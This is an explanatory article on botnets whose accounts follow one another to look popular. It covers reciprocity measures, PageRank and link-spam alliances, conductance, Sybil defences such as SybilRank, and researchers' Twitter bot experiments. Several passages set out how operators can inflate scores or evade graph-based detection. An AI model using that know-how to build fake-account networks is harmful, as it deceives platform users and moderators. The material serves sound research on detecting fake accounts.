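# Mutual following among social bots and the appearance of influence

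## Follow graphs, follow-backs and the look of popularity

A social bot is a social media account that software controls, completely or in part. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019) use this broad definition in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, and it covers accounts that post the time every hour as well as accounts that pass for people. Many social bots follow one another and also follow real users to get followed back, which makes each bot look connected and reasonably popular. A group of social bots run by one operator is a botnet. Security researchers often call its members Sybil accounts, meaning many fake identities controlled by one party.

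Researchers study this behaviour through the follow graph, a network in which each node is an account and an arrow runs from each follower to the account it follows. An account's in-degree is the number of accounts that follow it, and its out-degree is the number it follows. Posts travel in the opposite direction to the arrows, so if Ana follows Ben, the arrow runs from Ana to Ben and Ben's posts reach Ana.

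Twitter (X since 2023) and Instagram let users follow accounts that don't follow them back, while Facebook and LinkedIn connect users only in both directions at once. Valsesia, Proserpio and Nunes draw this distinction for marketers in *The positive effect of not following others on social media*. Renren, a Chinese network similar to Facebook, also requires both users to agree to a link. Every link on such a network is mutual, so an investigator learns nothing from the share of links that are mutual, and a fake account has no friends until it persuades somebody to accept its request. On Twitter, a bot can follow a stranger without permission but can't make the stranger follow back, so the return link carries information.

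### Why followers look like standing

A follower count is a reasonable sign of an account's standing when each follower has decided separately that the account is worth hearing. A follow takes up room in the follower's feed, and *Who Follows Whom?* (Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes follower ties as users' choices about what content to pay attention to. The count is a poor sign of standing if one operator made most of the follows, or if the followers only wanted a follow in return.

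Having more followers makes a user look more influential, but following more accounts has the opposite effect. Valsesia and colleagues compare two competitive bass fishermen on Twitter in February 2020. Randy Howell had 33,606 followers and followed 11,513 accounts, while Mark Zona had 36,276 followers and followed 155. In a set of 439,051 original tweets from one American metropolitan area, posts by users who followed fewer accounts drew more likes and retweets, after controlling for follower count and many other variables. In laboratory experiments, participants judged such users more influential, provided they already had a substantial number of followers. The proposed explanation is that a person who follows few others seems more autonomous, or less open to influence. An account that gains followers by following back also increases the number of accounts it follows, so it looks less influential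 than an account with as many followers that follows few others.

*The Art of Social Bots* (Latah, 2019) reviews experiments in which Kred and Retweet Rank, two services that scored Twitter users for influence, gave bots higher scores when the bots followed each other. PageRank is harder to manipulate because it gives more weight to followers who are well followed themselves and follow few others. Twitter used a version of it. *Twitter Algorithm Review*, by the blogger pashanomics, describes a step in the code Twitter published in 2023 that cuts the scores of accounts that have few followers and follow more than 2,500 others, apparently by a factor of up to 50. This step would lower the score of a bot that followed thousands of strangers and got no follow-backs. The cut appears to grow with the ratio of accounts followed to followers, so follow-backs would reduce it.

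X's current "For You" feed works differently and includes posts from accounts that the viewer doesn't follow. X (2026) describes a model that uses the viewer's history of likes, replies and shares to rank posts, and says it has removed every hand-engineered feature. Yet the same description lists "mutual follow scores" among the data the system fetches for each candidate post. The newsletter Machine Learning At Scale identifies these as Jaccard scores, which divide the size of two sets' overlap by the size of their union. Their weight in the final ranking is hard to judge from outside. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* cites experts who considered X's release of feed code not very meaningful because the data behind the model remain unclear.

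### Three kinds of link

In a follow graph with a botnet, a link involving a bot can run from one bot to another, from a bot to an outsider, or from an outsider to a bot.

Links between bots, or inside links, give each bot a minimum number of followers. If 200 bots all follow each other, each has 199 followers even if no human follows it. Yang and colleagues describe this among "fake followers", accounts whose managers are paid to have them follow customers. These accounts often follow each other too, which makes each one look more credible and keeps platforms from flagging it for a lack of followers.

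Bots usually follow outsiders to get followed back. Some search for popular accounts, follow them and ask for a follow back. Following outsiders can also help disguise a bot. ITPro's *Duo unravels massive three-tiered ‘crypto-giveaway’ botnet* reports that researchers at the security firm Duo noticed that many bots in a fake cryptocurrency giveaway botnet followed the same accounts, and guessed that the bots had picked these at random to look legitimate. Operators can create as many such links as the platform allows. Latah gives Twitter's limit as 1,000 follows a day, while *#TeamFollowBack* (Elmas, Randl and Attia, 2024) gives it as 400.

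An operator can't simply create followers from outside the botnet, and these followers can give a bot a real audience because its posts go to whoever follows it. But an outside follower may not read those posts. A follow-back account, human or automated, follows almost anyone who follows it. Elmas and colleagues distinguish active follow-back accounts, which follow others in the hope of being followed back, from passive ones, which only follow accounts that followed them first. The median follow-back account in their data followed about 3,400 others, compared with fewer than 800 for the remaining accounts. A bot with 500 followers of this sort has 500 links from outside the botnet but quite possibly gets very little attention from them.

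### Standalone, appendix and crossover botnets

Yan (2013), in *Peri-Watchdog*, sorted botnets by the follow links among bots and between bots and ordinary users. A standalone botnet has links only among its own bots. In an appendix botnet, bots also follow ordinary users, but no ordinary users follow them. In a crossover botnet, bots follow ordinary users and ordinary users follow bots. These follows need not be mutual, so a botnet whose bots follow celebrities who ignore them is still a crossover botnet if other people follow the bots. Bots can gain ordinary followers through follow-backs, but Yan had in mind a bot that impersonates a celebrity to attract fans.

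In this taxonomy, Yan was concerned that bots would pass an operator's commands to one another along follow links, hidden in ordinary traffic. This concern had little to do with popularity. A star network, in which every other bot follows one master bot, is enough to pass on commands, but only the master has any followers. An operator who wants every bot to look popular has to spread the follow links within the group among all the bots, which gives the group a higher density (the share of all possible links within it that exist).

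Standalone botnets are easy to spot, at least for the platform. Yan examined a 2009 crawl of Twitter with 41,652,230 accounts and about 1.47 billion follow links. All but 74 accounts belonged to one connected group, and the next largest group had three members. A standalone botnet of a few thousand bots would therefore stand out as the second-largest group. Yan warns that the crawl could have missed isolated accounts, since it found accounts outside the main group only if they had mentioned a trending topic. Twitter doesn't have this limitation because it has the whole graph.

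An operator can defeat this check for free by having one bot follow one ordinary user, which joins the botnet to the main mass and makes it an appendix botnet. Yan's check detects only groups that are completely cut off, while finer measures, such as conductance (the share of a group's link ends that lead out of it), show how isolated a group is.

### Measuring reciprocity

Reciprocity is the share of links that are mutual. Researchers compute it in several ways, which can give quite different results for the same accounts.

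The reciprocity of a whole graph is usually defined as the share of its links that are returned. If Ana and Ben follow each other and Ana also follows Cem, two of the three links are returned, so reciprocity is 2/3. Counting connected pairs instead gives 1/2, because one of the two pairs is mutual. Published figures differ in the same way. In *Mapping Social Media User Behaviors in Reciprocity Space*, Hironaka, Oshimo and colleagues (2026) collected 149,368,679 follow links around 48,830 Twitter users and found 21,482,872 mutual pairs. They reported a reciprocity of 16.8%, which is the share of connected pairs that are mutual, while the share of links that are returned is 28.8%.

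For a single account there are two natural questions: how many of its followers does it follow, and how many of the accounts it follows return the follow? Hironaka and colleagues answer them with two ratios:

- r_in = mutual links ÷ followers
- r_out = mutual links ÷ accounts followed

They add 1 to the top and bottom of each ratio to avoid dividing by zero, which barely matters except for very small accounts. *A Data-driven Study of Influences in Twitter Communities* (2013) had already used r_in under the name "reciprocal level". An account with an r_in of 1 follows everyone who follows it. A passive follow-back account fits this description, and so does a teenager whose twelve followers are all school friends.

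For each account, Elmas and colleagues divide the number of accounts that appear on both its follower and followed lists by the number that appear on either. This is again a Jaccard score.

Take an account with 100 followers that follows 80 others, with 60 accounts on both lists. Its r_in is 60/100 = 0.60 and its r_out is 60/80 = 0.75. The two lists together hold 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 different accounts, so the overlap measure is 60/120 = 0.50. For any account with at least one mutual link, the three are tied together by

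1/overlap = 1/r_in + 1/r_out − 1,

and the overlap can never exceed the smaller of the two ratios. A reader who meets 0.75 in one study and 0.50 in another may be looking at identical behaviour.

Measured reciprocity also depends on which links are counted. Elmas and colleagues counted only links among accounts in the dataset and found a graph reciprocity of at least 97% in eleven of their twelve communities. Those graphs include every account in a community, whether or not it follows back. When the researchers counted all of an account's connections and used the overlap measure, follow-back accounts averaged 0.83 and the other accounts 0.48.

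The follower ratio is cruder than any of these because it compares the lengths of an account's two lists and ignores who is on them. Hironaka and colleagues define it as accounts followed divided by followers and show that it equals r_in divided by r_out (in the example, 0.60/0.75 = 0.80). The ratio can therefore be the same whether r_in and r_out are both high or both low.

| Account | Followers | Followed | Mutual | Followed ÷ followers | r_in | r_out | Overlap |
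|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 | 80 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Ring of follow-backs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two separate lists | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small broadcaster | 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

A bot that trades follows with 100 other members of a ring has as many followers as accounts it follows. So does a bot that follows 100 strangers and is followed by 100 other bots, though none of its links are mutual. Latah reports that a balanced ratio of followers to accounts followed helps individual bots escape early detection, which gives operators a motive to maintain one.

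Earlier studies had found that follow-back accounts have close to one follower per account followed, so Elmas and colleagues tested whether this ratio could help identify them. They first followed 3,577 followers of known follow-back accounts, and 36% followed back. They then followed 2,969 accounts with a ratio between 0.95 and 1.0, and 39.9% followed back, so filtering by ratio added very little in this sample. It might work better among Twitter users at large, because the researchers had grown their sample outward from known follow-back accounts.

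### Automated, coordinated, inauthentic, influential

People who call a cluster of mutual followers a botnet tend to make four claims at once: that software runs the accounts, that the accounts act on a common plan, that they mislead people about who runs them or whether they are independent, and that they have influence. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false.

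Many automated accounts deceive nobody. The Twitter account @big_ben_clock imitates the bell by tweeting every hour, and Yang and colleagues point out that such bots don't misrepresent themselves. X's developer rules also let one operator run automated alert accounts for several cities, such as one for New York weather and another for Los Angeles. Such a group is automated and coordinated, but honest. Latah doesn't count human spammers and trolls as social bots, however malicious they are. An office full of staff running invented personas by hand is coordinated and inauthentic but involves no bots.

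Coordination is harder to establish when accounts are not automated. Elmas and colleagues found a community of fans of the Korean pop group BTS, many of whom promoted the same tweets. The researchers took this as a sign of weak coordination, though a shared taste in music would produce the same pattern without any plan. To look for automation, they followed known follow-back accounts again from new accounts named "DO NOT FOLLOW BACK" and assumed that any account that still followed back was probably automated. Only one of the BTS community's follow-back accounts (2%) did so, compared with 71% in the Pakistani community. A careless person could also ignore the warning, but carelessness alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

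"Inauthentic" is the hardest of the four words to define, because platforms broaden its meaning. X's *Authenticity* (2025) requires accounts to be genuine and transparent "as to their source, identity, and popularity". It bans coordinating to exchange follows but lets people coordinate authentically in support of a cause. Elmas and colleagues found American supporters of the Democrats who used the hashtag #FBR, for "Follow Back Resistance", to find and follow each other. If they are all real people who post as themselves, their exchange of follows still violates X's rule, because the popularity it produces isn't genuine. They would not be inauthentic in the narrower sense, which covers only misleading people about who runs an account and whether accounts are independent.

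Follow graphs support claims about influence less well than they support other claims. In a standalone botnet of 1,000 bots that all follow each other, every bot has 999 followers, but no human sees their posts unless a recommendation system intervenes. Their follower counts show apparent influence rather than a measured effect on what people see, share or believe. Faking the appearance of influence could in principle produce some real influence, because Valsesia and colleagues found that people engaged more with posts from users who seemed influential. However, their experiments varied how many accounts a user followed and did not test whether fake followers have that effect.

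## What graph theory predicts

If n bots all follow each other and nobody else, each has n − 1 followers, so every bot an operator adds raises the others' follower counts by one. A group of 200 needs 200 × 199 = 39,800 follows, which the bots can make within a day under either of the limits reported for Twitter.

When every bot in a group follows every other, all possible links exist, so the group's density is 1. The clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of an account's contacts that are linked to each other, is also 1 for every bot. Clustering is lower in ordinary networks, but it varies widely between them. In *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues cite averages of 0.79 for film actors who have worked together, 0.35 for the blogging site LiveJournal and 0.09 for chats on Yahoo! Messenger. A value of 1 across 200 accounts would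 look odd on any of these networks, but a value of 0.5 would be hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for that network.

### Why PageRank is harder to inflate

If N is the number of accounts in the whole network and out(u) is the number of accounts that u follows, the PageRank score of an account v is

p(v) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ p(u)/out(u),

where the sum runs over the accounts u that follow v. The score can be read as the share of time that an imaginary reader spends on v. At each step the reader moves, with probability 0.85, to a random account among those that the current account follows, and otherwise jumps to a random account anywhere. The 0.85 is the damping factor. As long as every account follows someone, the scores add up to 1 and the average score is 1/N.

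An account that nobody follows scores 0.15/N, all of it from random jumps. Now take a closed group in which each bot follows d others and has d followers, all inside the group. Each follower passes on 0.85 × p/d, so the score solves

p = 0.15/N + 0.85p, which gives p = 1/N.

When all the bots in a group follow each other, each bot's score is the same whether the group has two bots or 2,000. This mutual following raises each bot's score from 0.15/N to the network's average, and adding bots can't raise all the scores above that average.

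Following outsiders lowers a bot's PageRank unless they follow back. If half of each bot's follows go to outsiders who don't, half of the score it passes on leaves the group. The equation becomes p = 0.15/N + 0.425p, and the score falls to about 0.26/N. If only one follow in ten goes outside, the score falls to about 0.64/N. Following random accounts as camouflage therefore lowers a bot's PageRank considerably but leaves its follower count unchanged.

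A follow-back restores less of a bot's score when it comes from an account that follows many others. Suppose each bot follows 100 bots and 100 outsiders, and all 100 outsiders follow back. If each outsider has an average score and follows 200 accounts, the follow-backs contribute (0.85 × 100/200)/N = 0.425/N, which returns the bot's score to 1/N. The median follow-back account studied by Elmas and colleagues followed about 3,400 others. A hundred such followers with average scores would contribute only 0.025/N, raising the bot's score from 0.26/N to 0.30/N.

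An operator who cares about one account can do far better by concentrating the score. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, worked out the best arrangement for web pages, and the same mathematics applies to accounts. Let 100 bots follow one promoted account and nobody else, and let that account follow all of them back. With P for the promoted account's score and B for each bot's, both in units of 1/N,

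P = 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × B and B = 0.15 + 0.85 × P/100.

The solution is P = 86/1.85, or about 46.5, and B is about 0.55. Together the 101 accounts hold 101/N, the same total as if they all followed each other. The total for a closed group is fixed, and the pattern of follows affects only how it is divided among the members.

The promoted account has 100 followers in every row of this table:

| How the 100 bots and the promoted account are linked | Followers of each bot | Score of each bot (× 1/N) | Score of the promoted account (× 1/N) |
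|---|---|---|---|
| Bots follow only the promoted account, which follows an outsider | 0 | 0.15 | 12.9 |
| Bots follow only the promoted account, which follows them all back | 1 | 0.55 | 46.5 |
| The same, but each bot also follows one other bot | 2 | 0.71 | 30.2 |
| All 101 accounts follow each other | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the promoted account follows the bots back, its score more than triples, because the score it passes to them returns to it. Follows among the bots lower the promoted account's score, because each bot then divides its own score among more accounts. The operator therefore has to choose between making all the bots look popular and giving one account a high score.

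Mutual following still raises scores when it joins two promoted accounts. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina considered two spammers who link their target pages to each other and remove the links back to their own supporting pages. With 100 supporters on each side, their formula gives each target a score of 86/N, up from 46.5/N when the spammers work separately. The gain comes from the supporters, whose scores fall to 0.15/N.

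Such patterns are easier to detect the closer they come to the optimum, so Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina expected spammers to deviate from it. They also described a detection method that recalculates PageRank with random jumps only to pages known to be good, and flags pages that lose most of their score as suspects. In an index of 31 million sites, the method flagged about 25,000, of which roughly 95% were targets of very large spam operations.

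The method works because a closed group gets its entire score from random jumps. Without them, each bot's score p in a closed ring satisfies p = 0.85p, so it must be zero. However the bots link to each other, they can then score only through links from outside.

### Conductance

In a network of mutual links, the conductance of a group C is

φ(C) = cut(C)/vol(C),

where cut(C) is the number of links between the group and everyone else, and vol(C) is the number of link ends that belong to members of the group. An inside link has two such ends and an outside link has one.

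Five bots that are all linked to each other have 10 inside links. If they also have 2 outside links, their conductance is 2/(20 + 2), or about 0.09. With 20 outside links, it is 20/40 = 0.5. Larger groups need many more outside links to reach the same conductance. If 200 bots are all linked to each other and have one outside link each, their conductance is 200/40,000 = 0.005. To reach 0.5, each bot needs 199 outside links.

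Alvisi and colleagues compared conductance with other measures that might reveal an attack. A whole network's conductance is that of its most isolated group, leaving out groups with more than half of all link ends. They treated real networks as entirely honest, added a fake copy of each, and joined the two halves with randomly placed links. In a New Orleans Facebook network with 63,392 users and 816,886 links, adding the copy and about 8,200 links between the halves left the clustering coefficient at 0.25 but cut the estimated conductance from 0.020 to 0.005. An attacker can easily copy the clustering of an ordinary network, but can't copy links to real users.

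The protection is limited, because with ten times as many outside links, the estimated conductance rose to 0.031, above the 0.020 estimated before the attack. That starting value is also a reason for caution, since it means some group of real users in New Orleans had only about one link end in fifty leading out of the group.

### Trusted accounts and random walks

Sybil defences use these ideas to test individual accounts. They start from one or more accounts known to be honest and measure how easily a random walk, which moves from each account to a randomly chosen contact, reaches every other account. Most of these methods assume mutual links, so an investigator applying them to Twitter would have to discard unreturned follows.

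*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) assumes that an attacker can create any number of fake accounts but can persuade few real people to link to them. In this scheme, a link represents strong trust between people such as colleagues or relatives, who exchange a secret key outside the network, for instance by phone. Twitter users can follow an account without that trust or a key exchange.

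In SybilGuard, an honest account decides whether to accept a suspect by checking whether their random routes cross. Unlike in an ordinary random walk, each account fixes in advance, at random, which link a route will leave by for each link it can arrive by. Two routes that enter the honest region through the same link from a fake account therefore merge and stay together. This limits an honest account to accepting about w fakes per such link, however many the attacker creates, where w is the length of a route. In a simulated network of a million accounts, w was roughly 2,000, so ten such links could admit up to 20,000 fakes.

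The routes must be long enough for two honest accounts' routes to cross, but short enough to stay among honest accounts. If there are g outside links and n honest accounts, a walk of length w from a random honest account crosses an outside link with probability at most gw/n. For the ten outside links above, this bound is 2%.

Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, in *SybilLimit*, improved on this with many short walks. Each account records the last link of each walk, and an honest account accepts a suspect if their records share a link and a further check on the number of acceptances is satisfied. In a well-connected network with m links, the last link is close to a random draw from all of them. If both accounts draw √m links, the chance of a match is

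1 − (1 − 1/√m)^√m ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%,

and more draws bring it close to certainty. With a million links, a thousand draws each are enough for 63%. Walks that start among the fakes mostly end there, so they seldom produce a match. The number of fakes accepted per outside link falls to the order of log n. SybilInfer, another scheme of this family, uses random walks to estimate the probability that each account is honest.

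*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, presents SybilRank, which ranks a platform's accounts to guide its human moderators. SybilRank first divides a fixed amount of "trust" among accounts that moderators have checked. In each round, every account splits its trust evenly among its contacts. After about log n rounds, where n is the number of accounts, SybilRank stops and divides each account's trust by its number of contacts. The accounts with the lowest results are the most likely to be fake.

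Stopping the spread of trust early is essential. In the paper's example, 648 units of trust start on two of five honest accounts and spread among those five and four fakes. After four rounds, the honest accounts hold 550 units and the fakes 98. After more than fifty rounds, each account's share depends only on its number of contacts, so it no longer distinguishes honest accounts from fakes.

Mutual following does not help a bot under SybilRank. Links between bots bring no new trust into the group, and they lower each bot's score because SybilRank divides an account's trust by its number of links. If the links between bots and honest users are placed at random and the honest region is well connected, the number of bots that rank above honest users is at most on the order of g log n, where g is the number of those links and n is the number of accounts in the network.

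Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, tried SybilRank. Of the 200,000 accounts it ranked lowest, about 90% deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts that moderators inspected after user reports. This is good evidence that many fakes on Tuenti had few outside links. It doesn't show how many better-connected fakes ranked higher, and Alvisi and colleagues note that an undisclosed share of the remaining accounts were also fake.

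Simulations suggest that relatively few outside links can weaken the method. Cao and colleagues attached 5,000 fakes to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users. With 1,500 outside links, fewer than one for every three fakes, a random honest user ranked above a random fake only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### When honest users form communities

Random walks can also have trouble reaching real people. In *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and SumUp, a scheme that limits fake votes. They ran all four on an artificial network of two 256-account communities with few links between them, and converted each scheme's output into a ranking of accounts from most to least trusted. The rankings agreed closely in placing the trusted account's own community in the top half, but agreed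 little on the order within each half.

The researchers concluded that all four schemes amount to community detection, the search for groups whose members have more links to each other than to outsiders. An ordinary community detection algorithm found fakes about as well as the specialised schemes. It starts from the trusted account and keeps adding whichever neighbour gives the lowest conductance.

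The schemes fail when honest users form several close communities with few links between them, because a walk from one community then reaches the others about as rarely as it reaches the fakes. Viswanath and colleagues showed this by attaching 256 fakes, with 40 outside links, to a series of 512-account networks. They gradually rewired the honest accounts into two communities without changing the total number of links or how many each account had. The accuracy of all four schemes fell from good to nearly random.

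The test was repeated on eight real networks, including Facebook friendships, emails and scientific co-authorships. The more strongly a network was divided into communities, the worse the schemes performed, with a correlation of −0.81. Eight networks are a small sample, and the fakes were simulated, but the result fits the mechanism seen in the artificial networks.

An attacker can do still better by choosing where the outside links go. Viswanath and colleagues tested this on a Facebook network of 514 graduate students. They kept the number of outside links the same but let fakes link to accounts close to the trusted one, and the schemes began to rank fakes above honest users.

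SybilRank reduces the problem by starting from trusted accounts in several communities. Cao and colleagues divided Tuenti's users with a community detection algorithm, then had moderators inspect about 100 accounts across the main communities and trusted only those that passed. This helps real users who have few links to the rest of the network, but small communities without a trusted account can still rank low.

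People with few contacts also risk being treated as fake. Accounts with fewer than five links are usually removed before SybilLimit is run, because its random walks work better on the remaining network. Alvisi and colleagues found that this step removed more than 85% of the accounts in a network of Wikipedia editors' talk pages, in effect treating them as fake. A low ranking shows only that an account is poorly connected to the trusted ones.

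### A guarantee for one community

Alvisi and colleagues responded with a more modest goal. Their method gives an honest user a list of trustworthy accounts in that user's own community, instead of classifying everyone.

They warn against using just any community detection algorithm for this. The one Viswanath and colleagues tested can admit an unlimited number of fakes through two outside links. The attacker arranges the fakes in a chain, links each to the two before it and the two after it, and links the first two to an honest account whose other neighbours all have at least three links. The algorithm admits the first fake because it has few links, which makes the next fake the best choice, and so on down the chain.

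One method is a form of PageRank in which every random jump returns to the same honest account. It then divides each account's score by its number of links. Long walks between jumps are rare, so the scores favour the community around the honest account, and no jumps land inside a closed group of bots.

Alvisi and colleagues proved a guarantee for this ranking. Take a community C, and let τ be its mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which a random walk inside C no longer depends on where it began. The theorem requires cut(C) to be very small compared with vol(C)/τ. In terms of conductance, the condition is that

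φ(C) is very small compared with 1/τ.

If random walks inside the community take 10 steps to mix, for example, the method requires that far fewer than one in ten of the community's link ends lead out of it. When that condition is met, the method recovers almost all of the community and includes almost no other accounts, measured by link ends. This holds for starting accounts that carry most of the community's links, but it can fail for an account near the border with the fakes.

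The approach also held up better than SybilLimit in simulated attacks. On the New Orleans network, it separated honest accounts from fakes about as well as SybilLimit did, but with five times as many outside links. However, the theorem guarantees a good list only for the community where the walk starts, so it gives no way to tell a distant honest community from a botnet.

*Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (Isenmann, 2025) studies currencies that admit members through a network of personal endorsements. In theory, graph rules alone can't generally prevent huge attacks on these currencies, but they can keep attacks from growing large under the parameters of a real currency with thousands of users.

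### Inside links against outside links

All these defences depend on fakes having few links to real users, and an attacker who can get enough of those links doesn't need links between fakes at all. Alvisi and colleagues simulated isolated fakes linked only to real users, a pattern that other researchers had reported on Renren. Every method they tried, including their own, did worse than chance. A random honest account ranked above a random fake 45% of the time with SybilLimit and 37% of the time with their method.

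Methods based on conductance can't guarantee to separate fakes from everyone else once each fake has more than about one outside link. Simpler checks may still catch an isolated fake that befriends strangers at random, because its contacts mostly don't know each other and many strangers refuse its requests.

Refusals give an operator a reason to add inside links. Suppose real users accept a fake's friend requests with probability a, and the platform flags accounts whose acceptance rate is T or less. Other fakes always accept. To stay above the threshold, a fake must send more than

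(T − a)/(1 − T)

requests to other fakes for every request it sends to a real user. Alvisi and colleagues take a = 10% and T = 50%, which gives 0.8. It takes ten requests on average to win one real friend, so the fake needs about eight fake friends for each real one. A group whose members all have that mix has a conductance of 1/9, or 0.11. That is low, but well above the 0.020 of the most isolated part of the New Orleans network, so conductance alone might not single the group out.

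*SybilFence* (Cao and Yang, 2013) adds negative feedback from users to a graph-based defence, because fakes can evade such defences by soliciting many links to real people. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (2025) also draws on users' resistance to these requests. Other recent work trains neural networks on the graph. On Twitter, an unreturned follow is weaker evidence that an account is fake than a refused friend request, since people routinely follow celebrities who don't follow them back.

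The trade-off can be worked out for 200 bots if outsiders are linked neither to each other nor to more than one bot:

| Mutual inside links per bot | Mutual outside links per bot | Density | Clustering coefficient | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 199 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 199 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 199 | 199 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.10 | below 0.01 | 0.90 |

The first and last groups give each bot almost the same number of followers. The operator can build the first alone, but it is a perfectly dense, isolated cluster. The last is much harder to detect by density or conductance, but it needs 36,000 follow-backs from real users.

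Gaining mutual links with outsiders may not be very hard on a network with many follow-back accounts. At the 36% follow-back rate that Elmas and colleagues found in their first test, each bot would have to follow 500 outsiders to gain 180 mutual links. It would then follow 520 accounts and have 200 followers. It could even out these numbers by unfollowing the 320 outsiders who didn't follow back.

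The source of those follow-backs also matters. If the bots get most of their outside links from one close-knit follow-back community, the botnet is hard to separate from that community, but the two together may still have few links to everyone else. A random walk from a trusted account elsewhere would then rarely reach either, and a Sybil defence would rank both the bots and the real people who followed them back low.

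## Experiments with bots run by researchers

Graph theory can predict how many followers bots can gain by following each other, but not how many people will follow them or what those people will think of them. From 2013 on, several teams ran their own bots on Twitter to find out.

Most of these experiments measured success partly by Klout, a commercial service that rated social media users' influence from 1 to 100. *The Rise of Social Botnets* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives an average score of about 20, with the top tenth of users at about 50 or above. Klout kept its exact formula secret. It closed on 25 May 2018 (Engadget, *RIP Klout, the thing you didn't know was still a thing*, 2018), so nobody can now check the scores or repeat the experiments exactly.

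*You followed my bot! Transforming robots into influential users in Twitter* (Messias, Schmidt and colleagues, 2013) rated simple bots with Klout and a similar service, Twitalyzer. A bot posing as a Brazilian journalist reached a Klout score of 37.5. Another reached 12.3, little more than the 10 that Klout gave new users. The researchers concluded that simple strategies can make an account influential and that the two services measure influence poorly. The second conclusion undermines the first, because the scores were the evidence that the bots had become influential.

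### The 120-bot study

In *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014), Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues ran 120 bots for 30 days, and Twitter suspended 38 of them in that time. The bots drew 4,999 follows from 1,952 users. More than a fifth of the bots passed 100 followers, when 46% of Twitter users had fewer than that.

A later version, *An empirical study of socialbot infiltration strategies in the Twitter social network* (Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues, 2016), lowers the total to 4,601 follows but keeps the number of users at 1,952. It leaves out follows between the researchers' own bots. This exclusion alone can't explain the lower total, because it would also have reduced the number of different followers.

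The researchers split the bots into three groups of 40 and had all the bots in each group follow one another, so that none would start without followers. This gave each bot 39 followers before any suspensions. Outside accounts added an average of about 38 followers per bot, so about half of a typical bot's followers were other bots.

The 4,601 follows also overstate the audience, because they came from 1,952 outside accounts, which followed 2.4 of the bots each on average. It is also unclear how many of these followers were people. The researchers checked by hand that the roughly 600 users the bots set out to follow were human, but at least 1,352 of the followers were not among those users. The bots followed other outsiders only after being followed by them, so most followers weren't returning a bot's follow. Some may have been automated accounts or follow-back accounts looking for follows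 themselves.

The three highest Klout scores were 42, 39 and 39, and a fifth of the bots scored above 35. The 2014 paper compares the top three with members of an academic conference's committees, who scored between 19 and 56. All three scored higher than Fabrício Benevenuto, a co-author of the study, who had 27. This is better evidence of a flaw in Klout than of the bots' influence. According to the later version of the paper, other users retweeted, liked, answered or otherwise interacted with the bots' messages 1,991 times, or about once per bot every two days.

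Every bot had links to other bots, so the experiment can't show whether such links made suspension more likely. Most of the suspended bots were among the last the researchers created, which suggests that something other than the links led to their suspension.

Each group of bots targeted a different set of 200 users. One set was random, another consisted of software developers with no particular ties to each other, and the third consisted of developers who were densely connected in the follow graph. The bots that targeted the densely connected developers gained the fewest followers, while those that targeted the unconnected developers gained the most. This fits the assumption behind Sybil defences that fake accounts struggle to form links inside a close community. But the densely connected developers also differed in other ways, including having more followers to begin with. In their 2014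 paper, Freitas and colleagues also mention an earlier Facebook study in which bots quite easily infiltrated networks of an organisation's members.

The researchers varied three other traits of the bots, with five bots for each combination within a group. But they compared only the 82 bots that Twitter hadn't suspended, an average of three or four per combination. Differences between such small sets could easily come from one or two unusually successful bots.

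### Bots that raised each other's scores

Zhang and colleagues, who published their first results in 2013, ran an experiment without real users. They started with 1,000 bots that had never interacted with another Twitter account and tested whether the bots could raise each other's scores on Klout, Kred and Retweet Rank.

Ten randomly chosen bots gained followers from among the other bots over 20 days. Their Kred and Retweet Rank scores rose with the number of followers, but their Klout scores didn't change. Another ten gained retweets instead, and all three scores rose. In the fastest test, retweets from other bots put a set of bots in the top tenth of users on all three services in two days. On Klout that meant a score of 50, higher than any of the 120 bots in the other study had reached with real followers.

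When the researchers held the number of retweets constant, Kred and Retweet Rank gave the same scores whether the retweets came from one bot or 100. Klout gave higher scores when more bots took part, which made it harder to manipulate with a small botnet.

The experiment is strong evidence that connections inside a botnet can produce apparent influence without any outside audience. The researchers chose at random which bots would gain followers or retweets, and the bots had no earlier activity that could explain the rise. The Klout result is harder to interpret because, as Freitas and colleagues report, Klout considered both an account's follower count and how many of those followers were spam or dead accounts. Klout may have ignored these followers because they were bots, in which case real followers could still have raised a score.

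Zhang and colleagues proposed that influence scores should count only the actions of credible users. Like SybilRank, their method starts from accounts known to be genuine. It gives these accounts credits. Each account keeps one and passes the rest to the accounts it has retweeted, replied to or mentioned. Any account that ends up with a credit counts as credible. Accounts do not pass credits to those they only follow, because real people often follow back carelessly.

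The method then limits how much one credible user can add to somebody's score. If that user has acted on the person's account a times, the contribution is

f(a) = a for a = 0 or 1, and f(a) = 1 + e^(−1/a) for a ≥ 2.

One retweet from a user adds 1 point, two from the same user add a total of about 1.61, and a hundred add about 1.99. No user can add as much as 2, so a bot that counts as credible adds little more by repeatedly retweeting the same account.

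The researchers tested the method on Twitter data from four American cities. They attached a botnet of equal size to each city's network, with every bot connected to every other. At least 70% of the real users ranked in the top tenth stayed there. The highest-ranked bot was outside the top 40% when the links from real users to bots were random, and outside the top 20% when the links came from users close to the trusted accounts.

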